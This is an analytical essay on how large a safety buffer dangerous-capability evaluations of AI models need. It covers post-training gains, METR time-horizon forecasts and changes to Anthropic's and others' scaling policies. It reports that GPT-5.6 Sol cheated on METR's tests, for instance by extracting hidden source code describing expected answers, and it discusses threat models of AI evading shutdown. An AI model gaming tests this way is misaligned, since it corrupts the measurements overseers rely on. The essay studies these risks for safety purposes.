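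DeepSeek's run seems to contain an example. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped at that step. The timing suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back. Users can also devote computation to several answers at once. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question several times and submitted the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

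Newer models can be just as sensitive to reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, with the same weights. A review of company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), notes that post-training enhancements scale much further with reasoning models, because users can often raise capability by adding computation. An evaluator can check for this sensitivity by running the test at several token budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what a well-funded attacker could get.

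### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

If capability rises smoothly during reinforcement learning, a developer can test a checkpoint and extrapolate. Average scores mostly do rise smoothly. *iCoder-27B* (2026) tracked a programming model through one run, and its mean score on six benchmarks rose from 45.8% at step 20 to 54.3% at step 160. About 59% of the gain came in roughly the first hundred steps.

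The average gain was 8.5 points, but gains varied widely between benchmarks. The score rose by 26 points on KernelBench, which requires complete, optimised programs, but by only 2.9 points on a benchmark where the model already scored 82.7%. A buffer based on the average gain would have been more than 17 points too small for KernelBench.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters to play chess, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Within the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same number of points. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. The findings are compatible because the middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line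 when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A developer that tests during the slow start may see little progress and wrongly conclude that more training will add little.

Forecasts also become less reliable as they extrapolate further, and for tasks outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such curves predicted mathematics scores well up to twice the compute used to fit them, while predictions for coding and planning varied more.

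Individual skills can appear suddenly even when average performance improves smoothly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes runs in which performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps, and offers a theory of why. The training method suggests one reason, since a model gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves, but the algorithm can quickly reinforce the first few successes.

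A flat reward curve does not prove that capability has stopped changing. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the average reward showed no upward trend over the last 150 steps of a 1,000-step run, but the share of questions in one group that the model could answer within 64 tries rose from 78% to 81%. This increase is small and could be noise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that testing intermediate checkpoints gives limited assurance if a capability can appear after a little more training. This is a bigger concern for a single dangerous skill than for a broad benchmark, where averaging over many tasks smooths out sudden gains on individual ones.

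### New abilities or hidden ones?

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do. To test this, they give both models many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt works. This measure is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that with enough attempts, base models matched or beat their reinforcement-trained versions. The base models could already generate the solutions the trained models produced. The range of problems a model could solve at all often shrank as training went on. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what this training can achieve.

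*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern and calls it decisive. After reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 points higher on single attempts, but its success rate within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so that drop equals one problem.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), early pre-training checkpoints of a small model improved little on arithmetic problems when trained with either correct or random rewards. Some later checkpoints gained up to 26.8 points from random rewards, though others got worse. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the checkpoints that improved must already have had the ability in some form.

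Other experiments suggest that how much reinforcement learning adds depends on the problem. In chess, researchers can calculate how likely a model is to choose each legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. On other hard puzzles it strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why success over many attempts hardly improved. They also cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning combined existing skills into new ones.

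For safety, the distinction matters less than it first appears to. Suppose an attack needs ten correct steps in a row, and a base model gets each step right 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the attack about once in 10 trillion attempts. If training raises each step to 80%, the model succeeds about once in nine. Every step was already within the base model's abilities, but the attack was out of reach in practice. (An attacker who could check each step before moving on would need only about 200 tries in total with the base model, so the danger also depends on how easily people can spot a correct step.)

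### What this means for testing a base model

If Yue and colleagues are right, a developer can give a base model many attempts at each task and use the share it solves at least once as a rough ceiling on what reinforcement learning could make reliable. The ceiling wouldn't cover other kinds of post-training, since they found that training on a stronger model's answers can add new reasoning patterns. If reinforcement learning can also create abilities, or make very unlikely ones more likely, no practical number of attempts would be enough to set a ceiling, and the developer would have to do some reinforcement learning before the test.

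Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, show how far repeated attempts can go. They adapted a scaffold so that base models could work on SWE-bench Verified, and compared two of them with their post-trained versions:

| Model | Base model, one attempt | Base model, best of eight attempts | Post-trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
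| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

With eight attempts, the Qwen3.5 base model at least matched the post-trained model's score, but the MiMo-V2.5 base model fell almost 15 points short of its post-trained version. The comparison is loose, because the base models got a different scaffold and a few opening steps from another model's work, and post-training included more than reinforcement learning. It still shows that the number of attempts that is enough for one model may be too few for another.

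Base models are also easy to underestimate. On a sample of 100 tasks, the MiMo base model solved 15% when it had to answer in JSON, a strict data format, and 42% in a format closer to ordinary text. A careless evaluator could have tested it only in JSON and missed most of the ability it had before any reinforcement learning.

A developer might instead forecast the score after reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments, how well a model predicted human games after pre-training was a very good guide to its later puzzle score, and a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same pattern. But Shen and colleagues found that models with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning. If that holds for much larger models, a buffer that covered the last model's gain may be too small for a successor with more pre-training, even with the same reinforcement learning.

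## How large must a safety buffer be?

A safety buffer has to cover several things, and a developer can combine them only if it measures them in the same unit. Effective compute is one candidate.

### Four factors

Suppose a developer expresses everything that could separate a test result from the danger threshold as a factor of effective compute. The safety buffer *B* must then satisfy:

*B* ≥ *G* × *P* × *E* × *M*

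- *G* is the growth in effective compute from one test to the next, including any training that continues while the testers work.
- *P* is the gain from post-training that the tested model has not yet had.
- *E* is the elicitation gap, the difference between what the testers got out of the model and what a better-equipped user could get.
- *M* is an allowance for measurement error, since the model may be more capable than its score suggests because of bad luck, broken tasks or doubtful scoring.

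If *G* is 4, *P* is 2, *E* is 1.5 and *M* is 1.25, the buffer must be at least 15x. The developer then has to act when a model reaches one fifteenth of the effective compute at which it expects danger to begin.

A factor of 1 means no allowance is needed. The developer should count each gain only once. If its measure of effective compute already includes better fine-tuning, that gain belongs in *G*, not *P*.

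### Anthropic's 6x buffer

Anthropic (2023) set numbers for two of these quantities in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten. It promised to test its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months. It aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, explaining that the buffer should be larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue during an evaluation.

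If we set the effective compute at the trigger to 1, the danger threshold is at 6. A model scores just under the trigger and passes. By the next test, its effective compute has grown to almost 4, and it sets off the trigger. Its effective compute can now grow by a factor of only 6/4 = 1.5 before it reaches the danger threshold. If the model took 60 days of steady training to get this far, it would reach the threshold in another 30 days, so the developer has at most that long to finish the evaluation and decide what to do.

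Suppose the developer finds a post-training enhancement worth 5x after the first test and does not count it as effective compute. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than that on the benchmarks they examined. At the next test, the model is at 4 × 5 = 20 times its level at the first test, about 3.3 times the danger threshold. To absorb this gain, the developer would need a 20x buffer. It could also keep the 6x buffer and test after every 1.2x of growth, which means about eight tests over the 4x of growth for which Anthropic planned one.

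Whether Anthropic would have missed such a gain depends on how it measured effective compute. It defined the term as roughly the compute needed to train a model without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. Under this definition, a fine-tuning method equivalent to 5x more compute would by itself require a test. But Anthropic's example of how to track effective compute was cross-entropy loss on a test set, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that learns to use a web browser or a hacking tool may become much more dangerous without predicting text any better. The test every three months was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, but such a gain could still go unnoticed for up to three months.

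Anthropic also built some allowance into the danger threshold. Its next risk level covered any model that could reach the dangerous capability with extra post-training that cost less than 1% of total training and used the best techniques known at the time. Testers therefore had to look for gains within that limit, and the buffer covered gains from new or more expensive techniques. In 2023 most known enhancements cost less than 1%. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took about 11% of the chip time of pre-training, so a 1% limit would now exclude a stage of training that can improve a model a great deal.

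Anthropic expected to need stricter numbers for more capable models. It suggested testing every 2x, or using a larger buffer to allow for the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation. With a 6x buffer, testing every 2x would leave a margin of 3x at the next test. The uncounted 5x enhancement would still take the model past the danger threshold, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3.

### From compute to test scores

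Because testers work with scores, Anthropic also had to express its buffer as a test result. To measure autonomy, it planned to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm that spreads to undefended machines. The model would get 10 tries at each task, with up to about $1,000 of computation per try. It would pass a task by succeeding once, and passing at least half of the tasks would set off the trigger.

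Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. Reinforcement learning gives some support to this view, since it needs only occasional successes. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of passing a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. The table also gives the chance of setting off the trigger, which requires passing at least three tasks out of five, if the tasks are equally difficult. Five is the number of tasks Anthropic listed as placeholders.

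| Success rate per try | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The rule is strict, because a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts still passes 40% of the tasks on average. But with only five tasks, the result is noisy. That model has a one in three chance of triggering the alarm, while a model with a 10% success rate has about a one in four chance of not triggering it. With 50 such tasks, these chances would fall to about 10% and 1%. Adding tasks is therefore one way to reduce *M*.

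Anthropic's rule covers more later improvement when a model's successes are spread across many tasks than when they are concentrated in a few. METR's agent based on the GPT-4 base model solved 5% of its tasks, and its best agent after post-training solved 38%. If the base model had a 5% chance on every task, it would have solved about 40% of them at least once in ten tries, and Anthropic's rule would have counted those as passed. If it always solved the same 5% of tasks and never the others, the rule would still have counted only 5%.

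Anthropic called the 50% rule a way to implement its safety buffer, but did not show that the rule corresponds to 6x of effective compute. To make that conversion, a developer needs to know how scores rise with compute. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of several language models on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. On their curve, dividing the compute by 6 divides the odds of success by about 2.5. A score of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.6, which is a score of 38%. The same 6x buffer comes out very differently elsewhere on the curve:

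| Score at the danger threshold | Score at the trigger, 6x lower | Buffer in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 50% | 29% | 21 |
| 60% | 38% | 22 |
| 90% | 78% | 12 |

If the invented cyber test followed this curve, its buffer of 20 tasks, from 40 to 60, would correspond to about a 5x increase in compute. Nobody knows whether a real cyber test would have the same slope. On a steeper curve, a 6x increase in compute would raise the score by more points, so a fixed buffer of 20 points would correspond to a smaller increase in compute.

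### Margins without a compute estimate

A developer can also add a buffer by lowering the score at which a model counts as having a dangerous capability, without working out how much compute the change is equivalent to. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, even after testers have used the best enhancements available. They suggest lowering either the success rate that counts as a pass or the number of tasks a model must pass, and cite Anthropic's rules as an example of both.

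They also think a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model. A company that serves a model through its own interface can inspect requests and answers, then restrict features or limit access when someone builds a risky enhancement. This works only while the company controls access, so it does not help if someone steals the weights.

In its example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, METR suggests a safety margin to cover improvements that the developer may make before the next evaluation, and those that malicious or reckless outsiders may make, especially if they steal the weights. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment to find out roughly how large such gains might be. For a model that had already had competent fine-tuning, the gain was 8 points, not much larger than the uncertainty in each score (6 points either way).

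Testers can also be too cautious. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* notes that they may overestimate a model's capabilities if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious ones, such as crashes caused by a broken tool. A developer that corrects generously for spurious failures and then adds a full allowance for elicitation may be covering the same problem twice.

### How fast enhancements improve

The factor *P* depends on how long a developer waits between tests, because researchers keep finding new enhancements. In work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate the rate, starting from Davidson and colleagues' survey.

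They first estimated what each technique would be worth on an "average task", usually less than on the benchmark where its inventors had tested it. A web browser worth 20x on question answering became 8x, for example. They then combined the techniques within each type and finally combined the types. To allow for diminishing returns, they ranked the types by their gains, *C*₀ being the largest, and gave each one a smaller exponent than the one before:

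Total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^0.6 × *C*₂^0.36 × *C*₃^0.216 × *C*₄^0.13

By October 2023, the running totals were 169x for better training data, 161x for choosing among solutions, 45x for prompting, 44x for scaffolding and 16x for tools. Multiplying these gives more than 800 million, while the formula gives about 45,000. The answer therefore depends mostly on the formula's exponent of 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary.

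Their trend line rose 10x a year. With other exponents they considered defensible, the rate ranged from 4x to 40x a year. The last column of the table combines three months of this growth with the 4x increase in compute Anthropic allowed between tests. It assumes that the measure of effective compute misses the enhancements.

| Exponent | Gain per year | Gain in three months | Combined with 4x more compute |
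|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4x | 1.4x | 5.7x |
| 0.45 | 6.3x | 1.6x | 6.3x |
| 0.6 | 10x | 1.8x | 7.1x |
| 0.8 | 40x | 2.5x | 10x |

Only the lowest estimate fits within a 6x buffer, and it leaves almost no room for the elicitation gap or measurement error. Anthropic's 6x could still have been enough if its models usually grew by much less than 4x in three months, or if its measure of effective compute included most of the enhancements.

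The forecast is weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues describe it as incomplete work with a lot of guesswork, published to get feedback, and ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. Researchers used more compute on enhancements as the period went on, which inflates the trend, but the data also leave out enhancements whose gains nobody could quantify. They expected these errors to roughly cancel, but had no experiments to confirm it. Their data also end before reasoning models appeared.

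They doubt that such a trend could continue for long on one base model. They argue that finding enhancements that make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming would be practically impossible, so GPT-2's total gain on that task must be below 10,000x. Their formula had already put the gain for the average task above 10,000x, which suggests that it overestimates the techniques' combined effect. They recommend that future work forecast test performance directly, because a compute-equivalent gain becomes hard to interpret over longer periods.

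### A buffer measured in time

A developer can forecast performance directly with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. The time horizon has grown exponentially, so the developer can estimate how much it will rise before the next test. METR's original paper discussed a doubling time of about seven months over the long run and about four months more recently. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The table applies these rates to an invented danger threshold of 40 hours.

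| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger if tests are six months apart | Trigger if tests are three months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8x | 22 hours | 30 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8x | 14 hours | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 4.2x | 10 hours | 20 hours |

This method has an advantage over counting compute because its trend includes the usual progress in post-training and scaffolding. The trend comes from models that developers had already post-trained and that METR ran in scaffolds. A developer can therefore use one growth rate to cover both *G* and the ordinary part of *P*, without estimating how much each technique contributed.

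METR has used this approach to judge whether future models might be dangerous. It considered two threats: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources, evade shutdown and keep running without human help. After evaluating GPT-5 in August 2025, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to either. "Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5, without risky changes to the model's architecture or what it could access.

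That definition had a flaw, which METR acknowledged in its next report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If an assessment covers only small improvements, it says nothing about whether the next improvement will be small. METR therefore switched to a fixed period of six months and estimated an upper limit for OpenAI's models in three steps:

1. It drew many random samples from its data. Each gave a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and a plausible time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
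2. It started the growth 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
3. It extended each sample into the future and, for each date, took the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

The measured time horizon at a 50% success rate was 2 hours 42 minutes. The upper limit for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times as long. Seven months of growth (five to April, plus the 60-day head start) at a four-month doubling time would account for a factor of about 3.4, and measurement uncertainty would account for the rest. METR thought most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours, which is 7.4 times the measured value.

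To deal with the elicitation gap, METR tried other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse than its own. It also relied on, but did not verify, OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance.

METR argued that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either threat. A model with that horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, and METR expected its time horizon at an 80% success rate to be about four times shorter. METR had also found that AI agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. These are good reasons to think that danger begins above 20 hours, but METR did not give a specific threshold, so nobody can calculate how much of the buffer was left.

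METR also said that its conclusion depended on the trend continuing, and that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could disrupt the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, measured above 16 hours, exceeding the limit projected for April. This does not show that the method failed, because the projection was for OpenAI's models and METR had since enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

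### When measurement error dominates

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR tested how much its estimate depended on scoring. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating runs as successes gave about 3 hours 50 minutes, and both changes together gave 5 hours 15 minutes. Scoring decisions could therefore change the estimate by a factor of 1.9, but all four estimates were well below 20 hours.

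By the next summer the problem was much worse. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World lists the three estimates that resulted:

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
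| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR's upper limit for April 2026, which had to cover both future progress and measurement error, was only about five times the time horizon it had measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Leaving the attempts out did not solve the problem either, because it removed the data for several long tasks. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

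Besides the cheating, METR had few long tasks to test with. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few results can shift a long time horizon considerably. METR considered none of its estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning would have been least reliable if Sol had broken with the trend.

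METR has since tried other kinds of evidence. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks over 10 business days and asked directly whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation report on GPT-6 Astra. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If both claims are true, *G* and *M* are growing at the same time.

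### Is the trend too slow or too fast?

A buffer measured in time depends on the assumed rate of capability growth, and the evidence on that rate from late 2026 is mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation of Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the same acceleration applied to time horizons, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and growth over six months would rise from 2.8x to 8x. A developer with a six-month schedule would then need almost three times the buffer. Some of the models behind the estimate were for internal use only, so a trend based on public releases could miss part of the acceleration.

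Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends exaggerate progress. He cites OpenAI data on real research work, where the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. By his account, a buffer based on those extrapolations would make a developer act too early.

Naam's evidence is relevant to the risk of automated research, which requires reliable work in messy conditions. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, and a slower trend at 80% reliability does not rule out a faster rise in rare successes.

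### One buffer or several?

Both methods can hide differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order is reversed in software engineering, where Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167. A developer that used only the overall index to decide which model was closer to a software-related danger threshold would choose the wrong one.

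Post-training gains vary even more between domains, so a developer needs a separate estimate of *P* for each threat. But a domain with small gains in the past could still have large ones later. Davidson and colleagues point out that techniques for one domain can often be adapted to another. For example, researchers first trained verifiers to judge solutions to mathematics problems, and could train them to judge instructions for biological experiments. The first successful adaptation might produce a jump that no one would have expected from earlier biology results.

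### The cost of assuming the worst

A cautious developer might choose a pessimistic value for every factor and multiply them. Suppose that its testing schedule fixes *G* at 4. For each of the other three factors, it has a best guess and a pessimistic value that it thinks has only a 1 in 20 chance of being too low:

| Factor | Best guess | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests (*G*) | 4 | 4 |
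| Post-training gain (*P*) | 2 | 5 |
| Elicitation gap (*E*) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Measurement error (*M*) | 1 | 2 |
| Buffer | 12x | 120x |

If the three uncertain factors are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their pessimistic values is 1 in 8,000. A buffer of about 46x would be enough for the developer to be wrong only 1 time in 20 overall, assuming that each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the three pessimistic values together gives a buffer more than twice that size.

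However, the factors may not be independent. A new technique that lets models reason for longer could add to the post-training gain, widen the elicitation gap for testers who have not adopted it, and take the model beyond the range the test can measure. The more strongly the factors are correlated, the closer the required buffer is to 120x.

A large buffer can burden a developer long before its models become dangerous. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a 6x buffer would set off a warning about nine months before the danger threshold, a 46x buffer 20 months before and a 120x buffer about two years before. During that time, the developer would have to delay its work or apply expensive safeguards that its models did not yet need. It might also learn to dismiss the warnings. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for this problem by letting itself design new tests if an investigation showed that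 the old ones had created a buffer larger than 6x and that the model was not close to dangerous.

It is often easier for a developer to reduce one of the factors than to accept a larger buffer. If it tests after every 2x of growth instead of every 4x, the 120x buffer falls to 60x and the 46x buffer to 23x. Better elicitation and more test tasks reduce the other factors, and they also make the developer more likely to notice a dangerous model.

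## What do company policies and public rules require?

In October 2024 Anthropic removed the 6x safety buffer from its policy, thirteen months after introducing it. None of the later rules in the table sets a numerical buffer. Most fixed testing schedules have also been dropped, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which each originally planned to test whenever effective compute grew by a set multiple.

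| Rule | When a test is due | Version tested | Allowance for later gains | Size of buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x of effective compute and every three months | Any model, including one still in training | The buffer | 6x |
| Anthropic, 2024 | After 4x of effective compute or six months of enhancements | New and existing models, without safety training | Informal forecasts | No number |
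| Anthropic, July 2026 | No test dates; reports every three to six months and for much more capable models | Released models and some internal ones | No set method | No number |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Aim of every 6x of effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Not fixed | A pass mark low enough to last until the next test | No number |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every 2x of effective compute during training | Base models and versions fine-tuned for misuse | Forecasts | No number |
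| OpenAI, 2025 | Before a release or another major change | The model it plans to release, with refusals minimised | Results treated as a lower bound | No number |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Before release in the EU, with lighter tests along the way | The model that the company will release | A safety margin | No number |

### Anthropic's longer interval

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), testing had two stages. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. If so, a comprehensive assessment followed. A model counted as notably more capable in either of two cases:

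- Its performance on automated tests in risky fields had improved as much as it would with at least 4x more effective compute.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolding and similar methods had accumulated.

Anthropic used calendar time in the second case because it could not measure the effect of these improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

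Anthropic's 2023 policy had allowed three months between tests. The company doubled the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and said the extra time had led to better elicitation.

The longer interval allows more growth in effective compute, which Anthropic's own figures help to estimate. In a footnote to the 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's leading models was growing about 35x a year, combining 4.2x from additional compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and, as an informal guess, 3x from post-training enhancements. At that rate, effective compute grows 2.4x in three months and 5.9x in six, almost the whole of the old 6x buffer. Anthropic also allowed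 itself about a month to complete an assessment and decide what to do, and after seven months the growth would be 8x.

This calculation may be too pessimistic. If Anthropic counted post-training gains towards the 4x limit, growth of 35x a year would require a new assessment in less than five months. But Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model and planned to track it during pre-training, using material such as code and science. Under a literal reading of that definition, a long run of reinforcement learning would not have counted towards the limit, and a large gain in reasoning could have gone without a comprehensive assessment for up to six months.

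In Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the main objection to the new schedule is that it did not guarantee a comprehensive assessment even every six months. Anthropic promised preliminary assessments "routinely", without saying how often. If it made them every two months, it might make one after five and a half months, find that no comprehensive assessment was due, and not make the next until seven and a half months. An Anthropic employee replied that the company meant six months at most. Another commenter thought it reasonable for the rule to say when testing starts, since a company may not know in advance how long a comprehensive assessment will take. The commenter added that such a rule does not quite guarantee an assessment every six months.

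Stein-Perlman thought a six-month interval was acceptable for 2024 models, but he expected it to become a problem when models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. He thought developers should then be uncomfortable relying on a months-old test, even one that left a buffer, and should test the final model before release. He acknowledged that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

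### An argument in place of the 6x buffer

Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer specifying a numerical buffer. New research could make a specific method obsolete, and the science of evaluation was too immature to predict confidently how large a buffer a model needed. The company had already had trouble with its own rule in one domain, where it had not designed its tests to establish a 6x buffer and relied instead on observations and rough predictions.

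In October 2024, a month after OpenAI introduced o1, Anthropic wrote that it considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Reinforcement learning, during which individual skills can appear suddenly, has since become a much larger part of training.

In place of a number, Anthropic required itself to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements. The argument had four parts:

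1. **Threats.** Anthropic had to identify the most likely and serious routes to harm, and show that it had not left out a route with substantial risk.
2. **Tests.** The results had to be strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to check that a low score was not due to a badly designed test.
3. **Elicitation.** Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards. They therefore used versions without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tuned them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.
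4. **Forecasts.** Anthropic had to estimate informally how much better elicitation might become and how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round of tests.

If Anthropic couldn't make this argument, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. In the invented cyber test, a checkpoint that solved 25 of 100 tasks would pass because it stayed below a trigger of 40. Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic would also have had to explain why the model failed the other 75 and why it was unlikely to reach 60 before the next round. This standard is more demanding if the company applies it strictly.

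A rule that relies on an informal forecast is also much harder for outsiders to check than a numerical one, because whether the forecast is good enough is a matter of judgement. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for that judgement. Stein-Perlman considered this procedure too weak for such a flexible rule and wanted strong outside audits.

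The argument also only had to cover "widely accessible" techniques, by which Anthropic meant those available to a group with moderate resources and without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. A long reinforcement-learning run on stolen weights would probably have fallen outside this definition. Anthropic left some margin in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning service or stole it in the months after the test, but said these effects were very hard to estimate.

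A footnote kept a small part of the old approach. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. This reduces the growth that the buffer has to cover, without enlarging the buffer. Anthropic set no margin for a model that already needed stronger security. Until that security was in place, it would pause the training of any new model that had reached the same level of effective compute.

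### From scheduled tests to scheduled reports

The trigger of 4x or six months was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May of that year. It disappeared with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24. Four smaller revisions followed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, the company must publish an assessment on three occasions:

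- Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its released models. The report also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks of automating research or of acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings.
- When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of that model.
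- When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either of those two kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

These deadlines are for publishing, and Anthropic decides when to run the tests behind each document and what "significantly more capable" means. In 2024 the similar phrase "notably more capable" meant a 4x increase or six months of enhancements, but Anthropic has given no figure for the new phrase. For an internal model, the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the risk, which may be some time after staff start using the model.

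The Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the latest comprehensive account may by then be seven months old. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance in version 3.4 to make the reports more thorough.

Version 3.4 also covers less than version 3.0 did when a model is used only inside the company. In February, Anthropic promised to report on an internal model that posed significant additional risks in any of its categories, including chemical and biological weapons. By July, only the risks of misalignment and automated research triggered a report. This change fits the view that misuse by people with few resources requires wide access, but thieves could still steal an unreleased model.

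Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy drops both the 4x trigger and the 6x buffer, mentioning them only in its list of past changes. No rule requires Anthropic to test a model during training, although it did test several snapshots of Claude Opus 5. The policy contains one numerical threshold. Anthropic would consider AI research dramatically accelerated if AI progress became twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. If effective compute would otherwise grow 9x in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81x.

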